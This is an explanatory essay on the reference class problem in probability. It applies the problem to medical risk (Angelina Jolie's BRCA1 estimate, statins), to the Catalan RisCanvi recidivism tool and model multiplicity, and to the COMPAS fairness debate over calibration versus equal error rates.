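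Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. Jolie can accept that all the conditional probabilities are true and still not know which to act on. The probability conditional on everything she knows seems the natural choice, but nobody has observed the corresponding frequency.

### Degrees of belief in the clinic

Two philosophers of medicine have argued over whether it helps to treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief. Jonathan Fuller's *Epidemiological Evidence* (2020) starts from a Mayo Clinic chart for patients considering statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In one low-risk population, three people in 100 will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and two will with it. Doctors tend to tell each patient that the drug lowers "your risk" from 3 to 2 percent, as if every patient's body had a 3 percent tendency to have a heart attack.

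Fuller doubts that they know this. Heart attacks result from blocked arteries, and it isn't obvious that the process involves any chance. If it doesn't, three of the 100 people had a risk of 100 percent and the other 97 had none. The trials also don't measure individual tendencies; they count how many people in a group have heart attacks. The fall from three heart attacks to two is a net figure, since the drug might have prevented three and caused two.

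He proposes that 3 percent is how confident a doctor should be if the study is the only evidence about the patient. Similarly, a doctor who draws a ball without looking from an urn with three grey balls in 100 should be 3 percent confident that it is grey, even though its colour is already fixed. On this view, saying that a statin lowers the risk means comparing two degrees of belief, one for the patient with treatment and one without. The difference still reflects a real effect of the drug, because trials measured that effect.

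Arjun Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this does not solve the hard part of the problem. A doctor nearly always has other evidence, such as that the patient smokes or has diabetes, and a rational degree of belief must take account of all of it. Calling the probability a degree of belief does not help the doctor work out what it should be. Fuller admits that his number is a fact about a population and that part of the problem remains unsolved. His proposal does remove a mistake, since a doctor can use the 3 percent without claiming to have measured anything in the patient's body.

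Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Their benefits might add up, cancel out or turn into harm, and he says that without evidence of how the drugs interact, there is no rational degree of belief. This seems too strong, because the patient must still decide whether to take both, and Devanesan agrees that acting requires some degree of belief. In the hospital example, adding Alice's two risk factors gave 27 percent and multiplying them gave 47 percent. Those figures are too far apart for us to be confident in either, but they are a better basis for planning her care than no figure.

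His remedy is to build a model of causes and derive the individual's probability from it. For Jolie, such a model would clarify how to count her family history. If she had not been tested, her mother's cancer would raise her estimated risk, partly because it suggests a mutation in the family. Once a test has found the mutation, counting that evidence again would exaggerate the risk. Her mother's cancer should then add only the effect of anything else that relatives share, such as other genes that raise a carrier's risk. Jackson's team came close to measuring this effect by comparing carriers who had affected relatives with carriers who did not. The causal model shows which comparison to make, but the size of the effect still has to be estimated from records of other women, and someone has to choose which records to use.

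### A patient who decides once

Höltgen starts from the claim that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some facts about a situation and turns them into a number. Jolie's doctors treated her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up how often such women develop breast cancer. Even a casino's odds depend on which facts one ignores. For example, in the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds.

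Dawid asks whether the 87 percent was Jolie's own risk. Höltgen answers that it was, provided we remember that the doctors constructed the number rather than discovering it in her. Another method could give her a different risk, and he sees no problem with that, as long as we choose a method that should be calibrated on the cases we care about.

He supports this with an argument about decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes three. If the probability of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so taking it is better when p exceeds 0.25. If the forecaster is calibrated, ten of 100 days with a forecast of 10 percent will be wet. Leaving the umbrella at home on all of those days causes 30 units of annoyance, and carrying it causes 90. Höltgen proves more generally that if predictions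 are calibrated on each set of outcomes that matter equally to a person, the person's expected total equals the actual total. The argument doesn't require knowing which days will be wet, or whether each day has a true probability of rain.

The argument works only if there are many days. A doctor who advises 100 women with a risk of 87 percent can expect about 87 cancers if none of them has surgery, give or take three or four if the cases are independent. Jolie will either get cancer or not, and a forecast for one person can be perfectly calibrated only if it is 0 or 100 percent. Höltgen gives the choice of breast cancer treatment as an example of a rare, high-stakes decision, and says calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for.

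He still thinks that a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next prediction. This is plausible, but his mathematics is much stronger for large samples. If a method's predictions are too high by 20 points on average over a whole population, the error will look smaller than five points in at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases. For samples of one case, the same formula gives an upper limit of 99 percent.

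He also suggests that we judge a general policy instead of a single decision, and that people who face a few grave choices may reasonably be more cautious than the expected total implies. He notes that this puts doctor and patient in different positions. The philosopher Charles Peirce gave a more demanding answer in 1878, that a logical person must care about the whole community's results, not only their own. A health service can follow this advice, but few patients would consider it a good enough reason to have an operation.

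Even with many patients, calibration may not settle which method to use. A single figure for every BRCA1 carrier can be calibrated on carriers as a whole, like the hospital's flat 5 percent. Separate figures for women with and without an affected relative would be more useful to a patient who knows her family history, and Höltgen agrees that informative predictions are better. But the same reasoning supports dividing the women further, until each group is too small to check the calibration. Höltgen's account, like Hájek's, removes the need to search for a true probability. A patient who decides once still faces Hájek's epistemological problem, because she needs to know which sets a method should be calibrated on. Roth and Tolbert likewise think that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

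A patient can sometimes decide about surgery without settling which reference class she belongs to. On Jolie's figures, surgery cuts the risk of breast cancer by about 94 percent. That is a reduction of 82 percentage points for a woman who starts at 87 percent, 61 points from 65 percent, and 32 points from 34 percent, the UK Biobank figure up to age 60. A woman who would accept the operation for a reduction of 20 points will choose it whichever class she uses, but one who would accept it only for 50 points has to decide whether she is more like the clinic families or the volunteers. If Manchanda and colleagues are right that the average carrier's risk justifies treatment even without a family history, the choice of class will often make no difference to what doctors recommend, though it may still matter to the woman.

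The best reference class can also depend on the decision. In 2015 Jolie had her ovaries and fallopian tubes removed as well. According to Fred Hutch, her doctors had advised operating about ten years before the earliest age at which any of her female relatives had developed cancer. They thought a handful of relatives was enough to decide when to operate, although that group is far too small for estimating a rate.

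## RisCanvi: equally accurate models that disagree about the same prisoner

Angelina Jolie could decide for herself what to do about her doctors' estimate, but prisoners in Catalonia get a risk estimate that other people act on. Since 2009 Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi (Catalan for "risk change"), a system that estimates, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. Staff record 43 facts about each prisoner. Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which the person first broke the law, and 23 can change, such as education, drug use and criminal friendships. A logistic regression turns these facts into a risk, which cut-offs class as low, medium or high. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers use the rating in evaluations that courts consider when they decide on parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates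 are paroled*, staff can reject the algorithm's result, but their evaluation matches it in the great majority of cases.

The Eticas Foundation reports that officials first tested the system for 16 months on 675 randomly chosen prisoners, with a control group of 225. The officials said that the reliability of predictions rose from 67 percent with clinical judgement alone to 75 percent with the algorithm's help. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit published by the Catalan justice department, found weaker results for general reoffending. The full version of RisCanvi had an AUROC of 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 65 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Because the cut-offs keep false alarms rare, 81 percent of reoffenders did not receive a high-risk rating.

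For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo assembled much better records. A return to prison does not always mean reoffending, because courts are slow and people sometimes go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo counted a release as reoffending only if the person committed a new crime within five years and went to prison for it. They worked with researchers at the justice department to write a program that applies the legal rules, and corrected it until its labels matched the researchers' labels. The resulting dataset has 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data.

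### Three base rates for one prisoner

| Group | Releases | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,542 | 39% |
| Aged 30 or over | 14,049 | 36% |
| Under 30 | 3,493 | 50% |
| Women | 655 | 47% |
| Men | 16,887 | 38% |
| Foreigners | 5,757 | 42% |
| Nationals | 11,785 | 37% |

Elena, an invented prisoner, is a 45-year-old foreign woman. The base rate is 42 percent for foreigners, 47 percent for women and 36 percent for people over 30. Even for women, the smallest of these groups, the standard error is only two points, so chance does not explain the gap between 36 and 47 percent.

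If age, sex and nationality were unrelated among these prisoners, about 170 of the releases would be of foreign women aged 30 or over. That is enough to estimate their rate to within about four points, but Singh and Castillo do not report it. We can still combine the three rates by adding their differences from the overall 39 percent, which gives 39 + 3 + 8 − 3 = 47 percent. Multiplying the odds gives almost the same answer, so the rule for combining risks hardly matters for Elena, although it moved Alice's estimate by 20 points.

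RisCanvi in effect compares Elena with people who have similar records of drug use, family support, impulsivity and so on. Nationality is not among its 43 items, and sex enters only through a question about gender violence that applies to women. Who counts as similar depends on the weight each item gets, and many different sets of weights predict reoffending about equally well.

### Measuring disagreement

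Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same individual. In practice, researchers allow a small difference in accuracy. They consider every model h with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, where L is the error rate, h* is the most accurate model of the same type, and ε might be one percentage point. They call these models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

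Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if we switched to one other model. Suppose there are 100 people in four groups of 25, and four models, each wrong about a different group and right about the other three. All four are 75 percent accurate. Any two disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 percent. The ambiguity is 100 percent, because every group is one that a single model gets wrong and the other three get right.

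A third measure, self-consistency, comes from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. It is the chance that two models drawn at random give a person the same prediction. If r out of K models predict that Elena will reoffend, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about her, out of K(K − 1)/2 pairs in all, so

SC = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2].

The 78 models form 3,003 pairs. Self-consistency is 97 percent if one model differs from the other 77, and 49 percent if the models split evenly.

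### Seventy-eight models

Singh and Castillo used models that work like a points table. Each of the 43 items gets a value of 0, ½ or 1. The model multiplies each value by a whole-number weight, adds up the results and predicts reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. They allowed no negative weights for the items, so progress on an item never raises a prisoner's score. They first searched for accurate models from ten starting points. For each one they found, they then looked for models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of it and whose error rates differed as little as possible by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

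On average, two models from the pool agreed on 91 percent of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent. On the remaining 30 percent, two models must have agreed about 70 percent of the time on average, which corresponds to a split of roughly 64 models to 14. Most of the people the models disagreed about had scores close to the threshold. The models differed a great deal in the weights they gave to the same item.

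Equal accuracy alone does not guarantee this much agreement. Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on average self-consistency. For a large pool of models with average error rate e, the limit is close to 1 − 2e(1 − e). Their points models were wrong about roughly 35 percent of the 2019 releases, so agreement could have been as low as 54 percent. That would have happened if about the same number of models had misclassified each prisoner, but the models were mostly wrong about the same people.

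Agreement among all the models is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is right. The published error rates imply that all 78 models predicted reoffending for about 40 percent of the people released in 2019, and only half of those people reoffended. If Elena is in that group, her chance of reoffending is about 50 percent, even though every model predicts that she will.

### Why COMPAS data gave more disagreement

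Earlier research on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, found more multiplicity. Marx and colleagues trained their own models to predict rearrest on public COMPAS records. They found that 44 percent of people could get a conflicting prediction from some linear model whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. The corresponding figure for RisCanvi is 30 percent, the share of people on whom the 78 models were not unanimous. Marx and colleagues also found that switching to a single rival model would change 17 percent of predictions.

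Part of the gap comes from how thoroughly the researchers searched for competing models. For each person in the data, Marx and colleagues computed the most accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction, then checked whether it was accurate enough to count. Singh and Castillo counted disagreements only among the 78 models they had found. When Marx and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, with a pool of 1,100 logistic regressions, measured ambiguity fell from 44 percent to 10 percent and discrepancy from 17 percent to 7 percent. A full search on the Catalan data could well find that predictions for more than 30 percent of prisoners depend on the choice of model, a question Singh and Castillo leave to future work.

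Cooper and colleagues also measured self-consistency, but they found much less agreement than the Catalan study did. They trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS data. Self-consistency was below 70 percent for about half of the people, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 50 percent, the level that coin flips would give. But each forest learned from a different random resample of the records, whereas the Catalan models all learned from the same prisoners. The forests' results therefore include the effect of chance differences in who was in the training data, which the Catalan study's 91 percent figure leaves out.

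Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements also helped, because fewer models satisfy them. This is plausible for the ban on negative weights, which stops one model from lowering a prisoner's predicted risk for a bad answer while another raises it. It is less clear that requiring similar error rates between groups helped, because *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research which found that such requirements can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary.

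Averages can also hide large differences between groups. For violent reoffending in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 73 percent among African Americans and 37 percent among white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measure from yes-or-no predictions to risk estimates. For rearrest, it reports an ambiguity of 39 percent among African Americans, 49 percent among white people and 98 percent among Hispanics. In Catalonia, agreement was well above the theoretical minimum in every group, but Singh and Castillo advise caution about the small groups. If the 2019 releases had the same make-up as the full data, they included about 70 women, fewer than 20 of them foreign and aged 30 or over, so the 91 percent average is weak evidence about people like Elena.

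### The missing non-reoffenders

All 78 models learned from the same records, so comparing them cannot reveal problems in those records. A reoffence can be recorded as soon as someone is sentenced for a new crime, but it takes five years to establish that someone has not reoffended. A model built in 2019 can therefore use complete data only for people who left prison by 2014, a limitation that was hard to avoid.

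Singh and Castillo kept to this limit. Their training data contained all 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, of which 44 percent led to reoffending. For 2015 to 2018, they could add only the 1,958 people already known to have reoffended. Reoffenders therefore made up (0.44 × 8,177 + 1,958) / 10,135, or about 55 percent, of the training data, compared with 29 percent of the people released in 2019.

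About 5,500 people released between 2015 and 2018 are missing from the training data. The overall rate of 39 percent implies that about 36 percent of those released in these years reoffended, so the rate seems to have fallen steadily, from 44 to 36 to 29 percent. The pandemic may explain some of the fall, since the five years after a 2019 release included the lockdowns. *Taxa de reincidència penitenciària 2020*, an official study of people released in 2015, ended its follow-up in December 2019 to keep the pandemic out of its figures. Anyone who wants a base rate for a prisoner leaving today has to decide whether the years before, during or after the lockdowns are the best guide.

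The surplus of reoffenders did not push the predictions up directly, because Singh and Castillo fitted the points models so that errors about reoffenders and errors about everyone else had equal total weight. But this treats each prisoner as a member of a population in which half reoffend. Suppose Elena's answers are as common among reoffenders as among other prisoners. The answers are then no evidence either way, so her chance of reoffending is the base rate, which is 55 percent in the training data and 29 percent among the 2019 releases. Equal weighting puts the threshold at about the point where answers are equally common in both groups, so a prediction that a prisoner just above it will reoffend would have been wrong about 70 percent of the time in 2019.

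The gap in the records may also have distorted the models' predictions. Suppose that after 2014 prison staff became more likely to describe prisoners as impulsive. Everyone in the training data from those later years was a reoffender, so the models would have learned to treat impulsivity as a sign of reoffending even if it was only a sign of a recent assessment. The error rates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The points models wrongly flagged 26 percent of non-reoffenders in the training data and 43 percent in 2019, while the share of reoffenders they missed fell from 22 to 17 percent. Ordinary overfitting would tend to raise both rates.

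Singh and Castillo tried leaving out the incomplete years, which avoids the imbalance, but the models were less accurate. They had to choose between an older class with complete records and a more recent one with some members missing.

### Giving the prisoner the benefit of the doubt

Singh and Castillo tested several ways to choose a prediction when the models disagree. An ensemble combines the predictions of all the models, while random choice picks one model for each prisoner. Their own proposal, the lowest-risk policy, gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models, so it predicts reoffending only when all 78 do. Of the methods they compared, it had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly.

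The table shows the models' error rates as numbers of people per 1,000 released in 2019, of whom 290 reoffended. Dribia Data Research recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a model built from many decision trees.

| Method | Reoffenders missed | Non-reoffenders flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used now | 244 | 37 | 55% |
| CatBoost | 35 | 331 | 71% |
| A single points model | 49 | 305 | 70% |
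| Lowest risk among 78 models | 90 | 197 | 71% |

Singh and Castillo argue mainly from *favor rei*, the legal principle that courts resolve doubt in favour of the defendant. Prisoners usually cannot see how a model scored them, so they cannot point out that an equally good model would have scored them lower. The lowest-risk policy automatically gives them the lower score that a successful appeal would have won. Unlike an ensemble, it also takes each prisoner's score from one readable points table, and it avoids choosing a model at random, which people tend to dislike.

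The policy of clearing all the contested prisoners works well because few of them reoffended. It misses 90 reoffenders per 1,000 releases, and the contested group contains about 300 people, so at most 30 percent of that group reoffended. Singh and Castillo attribute the success partly to the missing non-reoffenders. If so, the policy partly corrects for a threshold that was too low for 2019, and a single model with a higher threshold might have done as well. They did not include such a model in the comparison.

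Compared with a single points model, the policy wrongly flags 108 fewer people per 1,000 but misses 41 more reoffenders, an obvious risk to public safety. No measure of accuracy can determine whether that is a good trade. Although the policy is meant to favour prisoners, it would wrongly flag about five times as many people as RisCanvi does in its current use, because the present cut-offs are so lenient. The audit advised against setting such cut-offs on technical grounds alone. That seems right, since they affect how many prisoners face a warning more than the choice among 78 models does.

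The policy's leniency also depends on how many models the researchers find, because adding a model to the pool can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. With a large enough pool, almost everyone near the threshold would be rated low. Singh and Castillo found that gaps in error rates between groups stayed comparable to those of the other methods only when the models were within three percentage points of the best. They also accept that different models would score different prisoners. When the pool changes, Elena's score might rise between two assessments because the new models give less weight to a course she has completed.

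Cooper and colleagues note that a majority vote does not help a person on whom the models are evenly split, so their ensemble makes no prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level. At 75 percent, at least 87 of 101 models must agree. On a standard census dataset used to predict income, single models were wrong 17 percent of the time. The ensemble misclassified 8 percent of the people for whom it made a prediction, and would have misclassified nearly 40 percent of the rest. With the COMPAS forests, however, almost half of all cases would have been left undecided. Catalan law requires a risk assessment before release, so staff would get each undecided case back without a score.

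*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to alter the models until they agree, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. A later section covers Reconcile, a procedure of this kind.

### Fifty copies of a network for medical images

Neural networks disagree for more trivial reasons than points tables do. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 networks for each combination of image type and network design. Those 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies starting values as the main source of disagreement between similar networks, ahead of the order of the training examples.

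The 50 copies were not unanimous on between 1.2 percent of images, for one design on blood cells, and 50 percent, for another on breast ultrasound. The blood-cell networks had nearly 12,000 training images and were about 99 percent accurate, while the ultrasound networks had 546 and were less than 90 percent accurate. Where larger networks improved accuracy, their copies also agreed more often. On ultrasound, a larger version of one design raised accuracy from 85 to 89 percent and the share of images with unanimous predictions by 13 percentage points.

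The title's "equally valid" slightly overstates the result. Lockfisch and colleagues treated two networks as equally good if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. By that test, all but two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were as good as the best of their kind. A stricter test that compares two networks image by image found many more differences. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12 percent of the copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. But nobody could have reliably picked the best copy in advance, because networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images.

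Their remedy was an ensemble of up to ten networks that gives a diagnosis only when all of them agree and otherwise refers the image to a doctor. This usually made predictions more accurate and more stable, but it left some patients without a diagnosis. On breast ultrasound, where disagreement was worst, it failed to improve stability for two of the four network designs. On chest X-rays, some errors remained that no vote could have caught, because all the networks made them.

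Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a result showing that if the share of networks voting for a diagnosis is a calibrated estimate of its probability, two networks should disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. The Catalan models disagreed on 9 percent of prisoners but were wrong on about 35 percent, so their votes are badly calibrated. This is consistent with how often their unanimous predictions of reoffending were wrong.

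### Whether the score changes the decision

Disagreement between models harms people only if somebody acts on the predictions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether admissions officers did so at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models that differed only in their reference class, training one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models' AUROCs differed by about 0.01, yet the models gave 73.2 percent of applicants different scores. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

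Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.4 percent got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on admissions. Their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But because only about 4 percent of applicants get in, one point would change a person's chances by about a quarter, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that an applicant would care about.

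The result may have occurred because officers paid little attention to the scores, or because they used them but ignored modest differences. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Both are plausible because the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first and never used it as a cut-off. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider.

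Risk scores may influence decisions even when people are free to overrule them. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, although they were lenient with the young. In Catalonia, staff evaluations mostly match RisCanvi's, which could mean that staff follow the score or that they would have reached the same view without it. Singh and Castillo mention press reports of cases in which staff lowered a prisoner's high rating and explained why, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose release.

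## COMPAS: whether a risk score means the same for everyone who gets it

The best-known dispute over whether risk scores are fair to different groups of people concerns COMPAS, which American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe, now called Equivant, built it from 137 questions on matters such as earlier arrests, employment and criminal friends. None of the questions is about race. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

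In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high rating as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
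|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders rated low | 28% | 48% |
| People rated medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| All defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to get a low rating. Northpointe answered that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races, since Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend.

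*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested Northpointe's claim on ProPublica's data. Among people rated high, 75 percent of Black and 73 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 56 and 53 percent for medium ratings, and 35 and 29 percent for low ones. The six-point gap among low-rated defendants is too large to be chance, but it suggests that COMPAS slightly underestimated the risk of the Black defendants in that group, the opposite of ProPublica's complaint. The gap among high-rated defendants was wider for the separate violent crime score, where 47 percent of Black and 38 percent of white defendants had a new arrest for violence.

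Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium ratings with high ones. But the relative gap between Black and white defendants is wider when only high ratings are counted. By their own figures, 14 percent of Black non-reoffenders were rated high, compared with 5 percent of white non-reoffenders.

Neither side noticed at the time that ProPublica had left out non-reoffenders with less than two years of records but kept reoffenders with equally short ones, a flaw much like the lack of recent non-reoffenders in the Catalan training data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45 to 36 percent. The correction hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica emphasised, but it lowers the share of each rating group who reoffended, so the percentages that Flores and colleagues give are probably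 too high for both races.

### Why an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards

Northpointe's defence relies on a standard called calibration within groups. A score meets it if, for every score r and every group g under consideration,

P(reoffends | score r, group g) = r.

Calibration within each group requires that, among defendants with a score of 0.4, 40 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants reoffend. A weaker version requires only that the two percentages be equal. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Flores and colleagues could test only the weaker version.

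ProPublica's standard starts from what people did and asks how the tool had scored them. In its version for scores, reoffenders should have the same average score in each group, and so should non-reoffenders. Call these averages a₁ and a₀, and let p be a group's base rate. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their average equals the base rate, so p = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. This rearranges to

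p / (1 − p) = a₀ / (1 − a₁).

If a₁ and a₀ are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect tool, which gives every reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0. The right-hand side is then 0/0 and places no limit on p. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this result and showed that a tool can come close to meeting both standards only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

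The conflict is large at Broward County's base rates. Suppose that, for each race, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. Among 1,000 Black defendants, 514 reoffend, and the tool flags 308 of them. It also flags 206 of the 486 who do not reoffend, or 42 percent. Among 1,000 white defendants, 394 reoffend, and the tool flags 236 of them. It also flags 158 of the 606 who do not reoffend, or 26 percent. A tool that predicts equally well for both races by Northpointe's standard can therefore produce a 16-point gap in how often it flags people who do not reoffend, compared with the 22-point gap that ProPublica found.

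This doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable. The base rates are based on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for arrests and still exaggerate how often Black people commit crimes.

### The case for calibration

Since no realistic tool can meet both standards, many philosophers and lawyers have asked which one fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden compares eleven such standards and argues that only calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness.

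He imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads. The fairest and most accurate way to predict whose coin will land heads is to read the labels. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, 10 people in each room get heads.

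Predicting heads for every label above 0.5 wrongly flags 30 percent of the people whose coins land tails in room A and 40 percent in room B. It misses 10 percent of the people whose coins land heads in room A and 40 percent in room B. The base rates are equal and the labels are calibrated in both rooms, but the error rates differ because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Nobody has been unfair to anyone because of their room, so Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates.

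Hedden's argument for calibration is that it gives a score the same evidential value for every group. He prefers this wording to the more common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Without calibration, a score of 0.4 might be evidence of a 30 percent risk for a white defendant and a 50 percent risk for a Black one. Taking the score at face value would then seem to treat people differently because of their race.

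The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also thinks that a score "means the same thing" for two groups if it predicts equally well for both. But she does not use this as a measure of fairness, because she thinks it guides what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She instead compares the ratio of false alarms to missed reoffenders in each group, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as proof.

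### Hu's objection

Lily Hu argues that calibration within groups does not make a score mean the same thing for every individual, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, if 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants all score 0.4 and 400 in each group reoffend, the score is calibrated by race for these defendants. The reoffending rate could still differ between the younger and older defendants among them.

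| | Black: reoffended | White: reoffended | Rate in each race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 275 of 500 | 275 of 500 | 55% |
| 25 or older | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 25% |
| All ages | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

The score is perfectly calibrated by race. Suppose a Black man of 22 and a white man of 50 both score 0.4. If we classify them by race, both scores mean a 40 percent risk. If we classify them by age, the younger man's score means 55 percent and the older man's 25 percent. Calibration by race tells us what the scores mean only if race is the right reference class for both men, and the usual defence of the score gives no reason to think it is.

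A defender could ask for calibration in every group, but Hu argues that only a perfect predictor could achieve this. For any other predictor, one can pick out a group made up of its errors. The 800 people in the table who reoffended, for example, have a score of 0.4 but a reoffending rate of 100 percent.

This step is too strong if we count only groups that someone could identify in advance. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that the best possible predictor from a given set of features is calibrated in every group those features define, even if it is often wrong about individuals. If race and age were the only recorded facts, scores of 0.55 for the young and 0.25 for everyone else would be calibrated in every such group. Nobody deciding on bail can sort defendants by what they will do later, so the groups that matter in practice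 are those that can be identified in advance.

Hu's objection still holds after the correction, because real tools are not the best possible predictors and leave out many relevant facts. For example, according to ProPublica, 61 percent of men with a high COMPAS rating reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. The regression that Flores and colleagues used to clear COMPAS of racial bias also found a gap between men and women. Race made no significant difference to the odds of a new arrest after controlling for score, age and sex, but a woman's odds were 39 percent lower than those of a man of the same age and race with the same score. This implies that if half of the men with some score are arrested again, only about 38 percent of comparable women are.

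Hu adds that the defence is very ambitious, because if calibration by race settles what every score means, then race must be the right reference class for every defendant, and learning someone's age or sex should never change our estimate. Even a reliable method for finding each person's right class would not help the defence, because we could then look up the rate in that class directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

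Hedden's coins avoid the difficulty because they are labeled with their true chances, so no further fact about a person could improve the prediction. Courts have no such labels for defendants. Hu thinks simple examples like Hedden's have helped to hide the problem, since they tell us little about the people in them beyond which room each person is in.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that calibration was only meant to describe averages. If we pick a Black and a white defendant at random from those with a score of 0.4, they have the same chance of reoffending. Hu accepts this but finds it a weak assurance, because a tool scores individuals and gives no separate "woman score". It is little comfort to a woman with an inflated score that scores are accurate on average for another group she belongs to.

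A county planning its jail capacity, though, needs only averages, as did the hospital manager deciding how many beds to keep free. The reply fails for a judge deciding about one defendant whose age and sex are known.

Another reply is that some groups matter more morally than others. Hedden says he is concerned with unfairness to people because of their membership in a group, and race has a history that being under 25 does not. Hu answers that statistics alone cannot show that a person got a wrong score because of their race. The 22-year-old with a score of 0.4 is Black, male and young, and we cannot tell from the score which of these, if any, explains the error. To find out, we would have to examine how the tool works and how its makers collected the data.

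The philosopher Benjamin Eva also thinks that fairness concerns only socially significant groups, and that errors within them may cancel out. In his example, an insurer's algorithm estimates a 5 percent accident risk for drivers with good credit and 10 percent for those with bad credit.

| | Score | Young drivers' rate | Old drivers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

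The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with the same score, old drivers with good credit are safer than young drivers, and old drivers with bad credit are more dangerous. Eva considers the algorithm fair because these differences offset each other. Hu replies that this doesn't help an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. She also thinks it unfair to sort young drivers by credit, since credit doesn't predict their risk.

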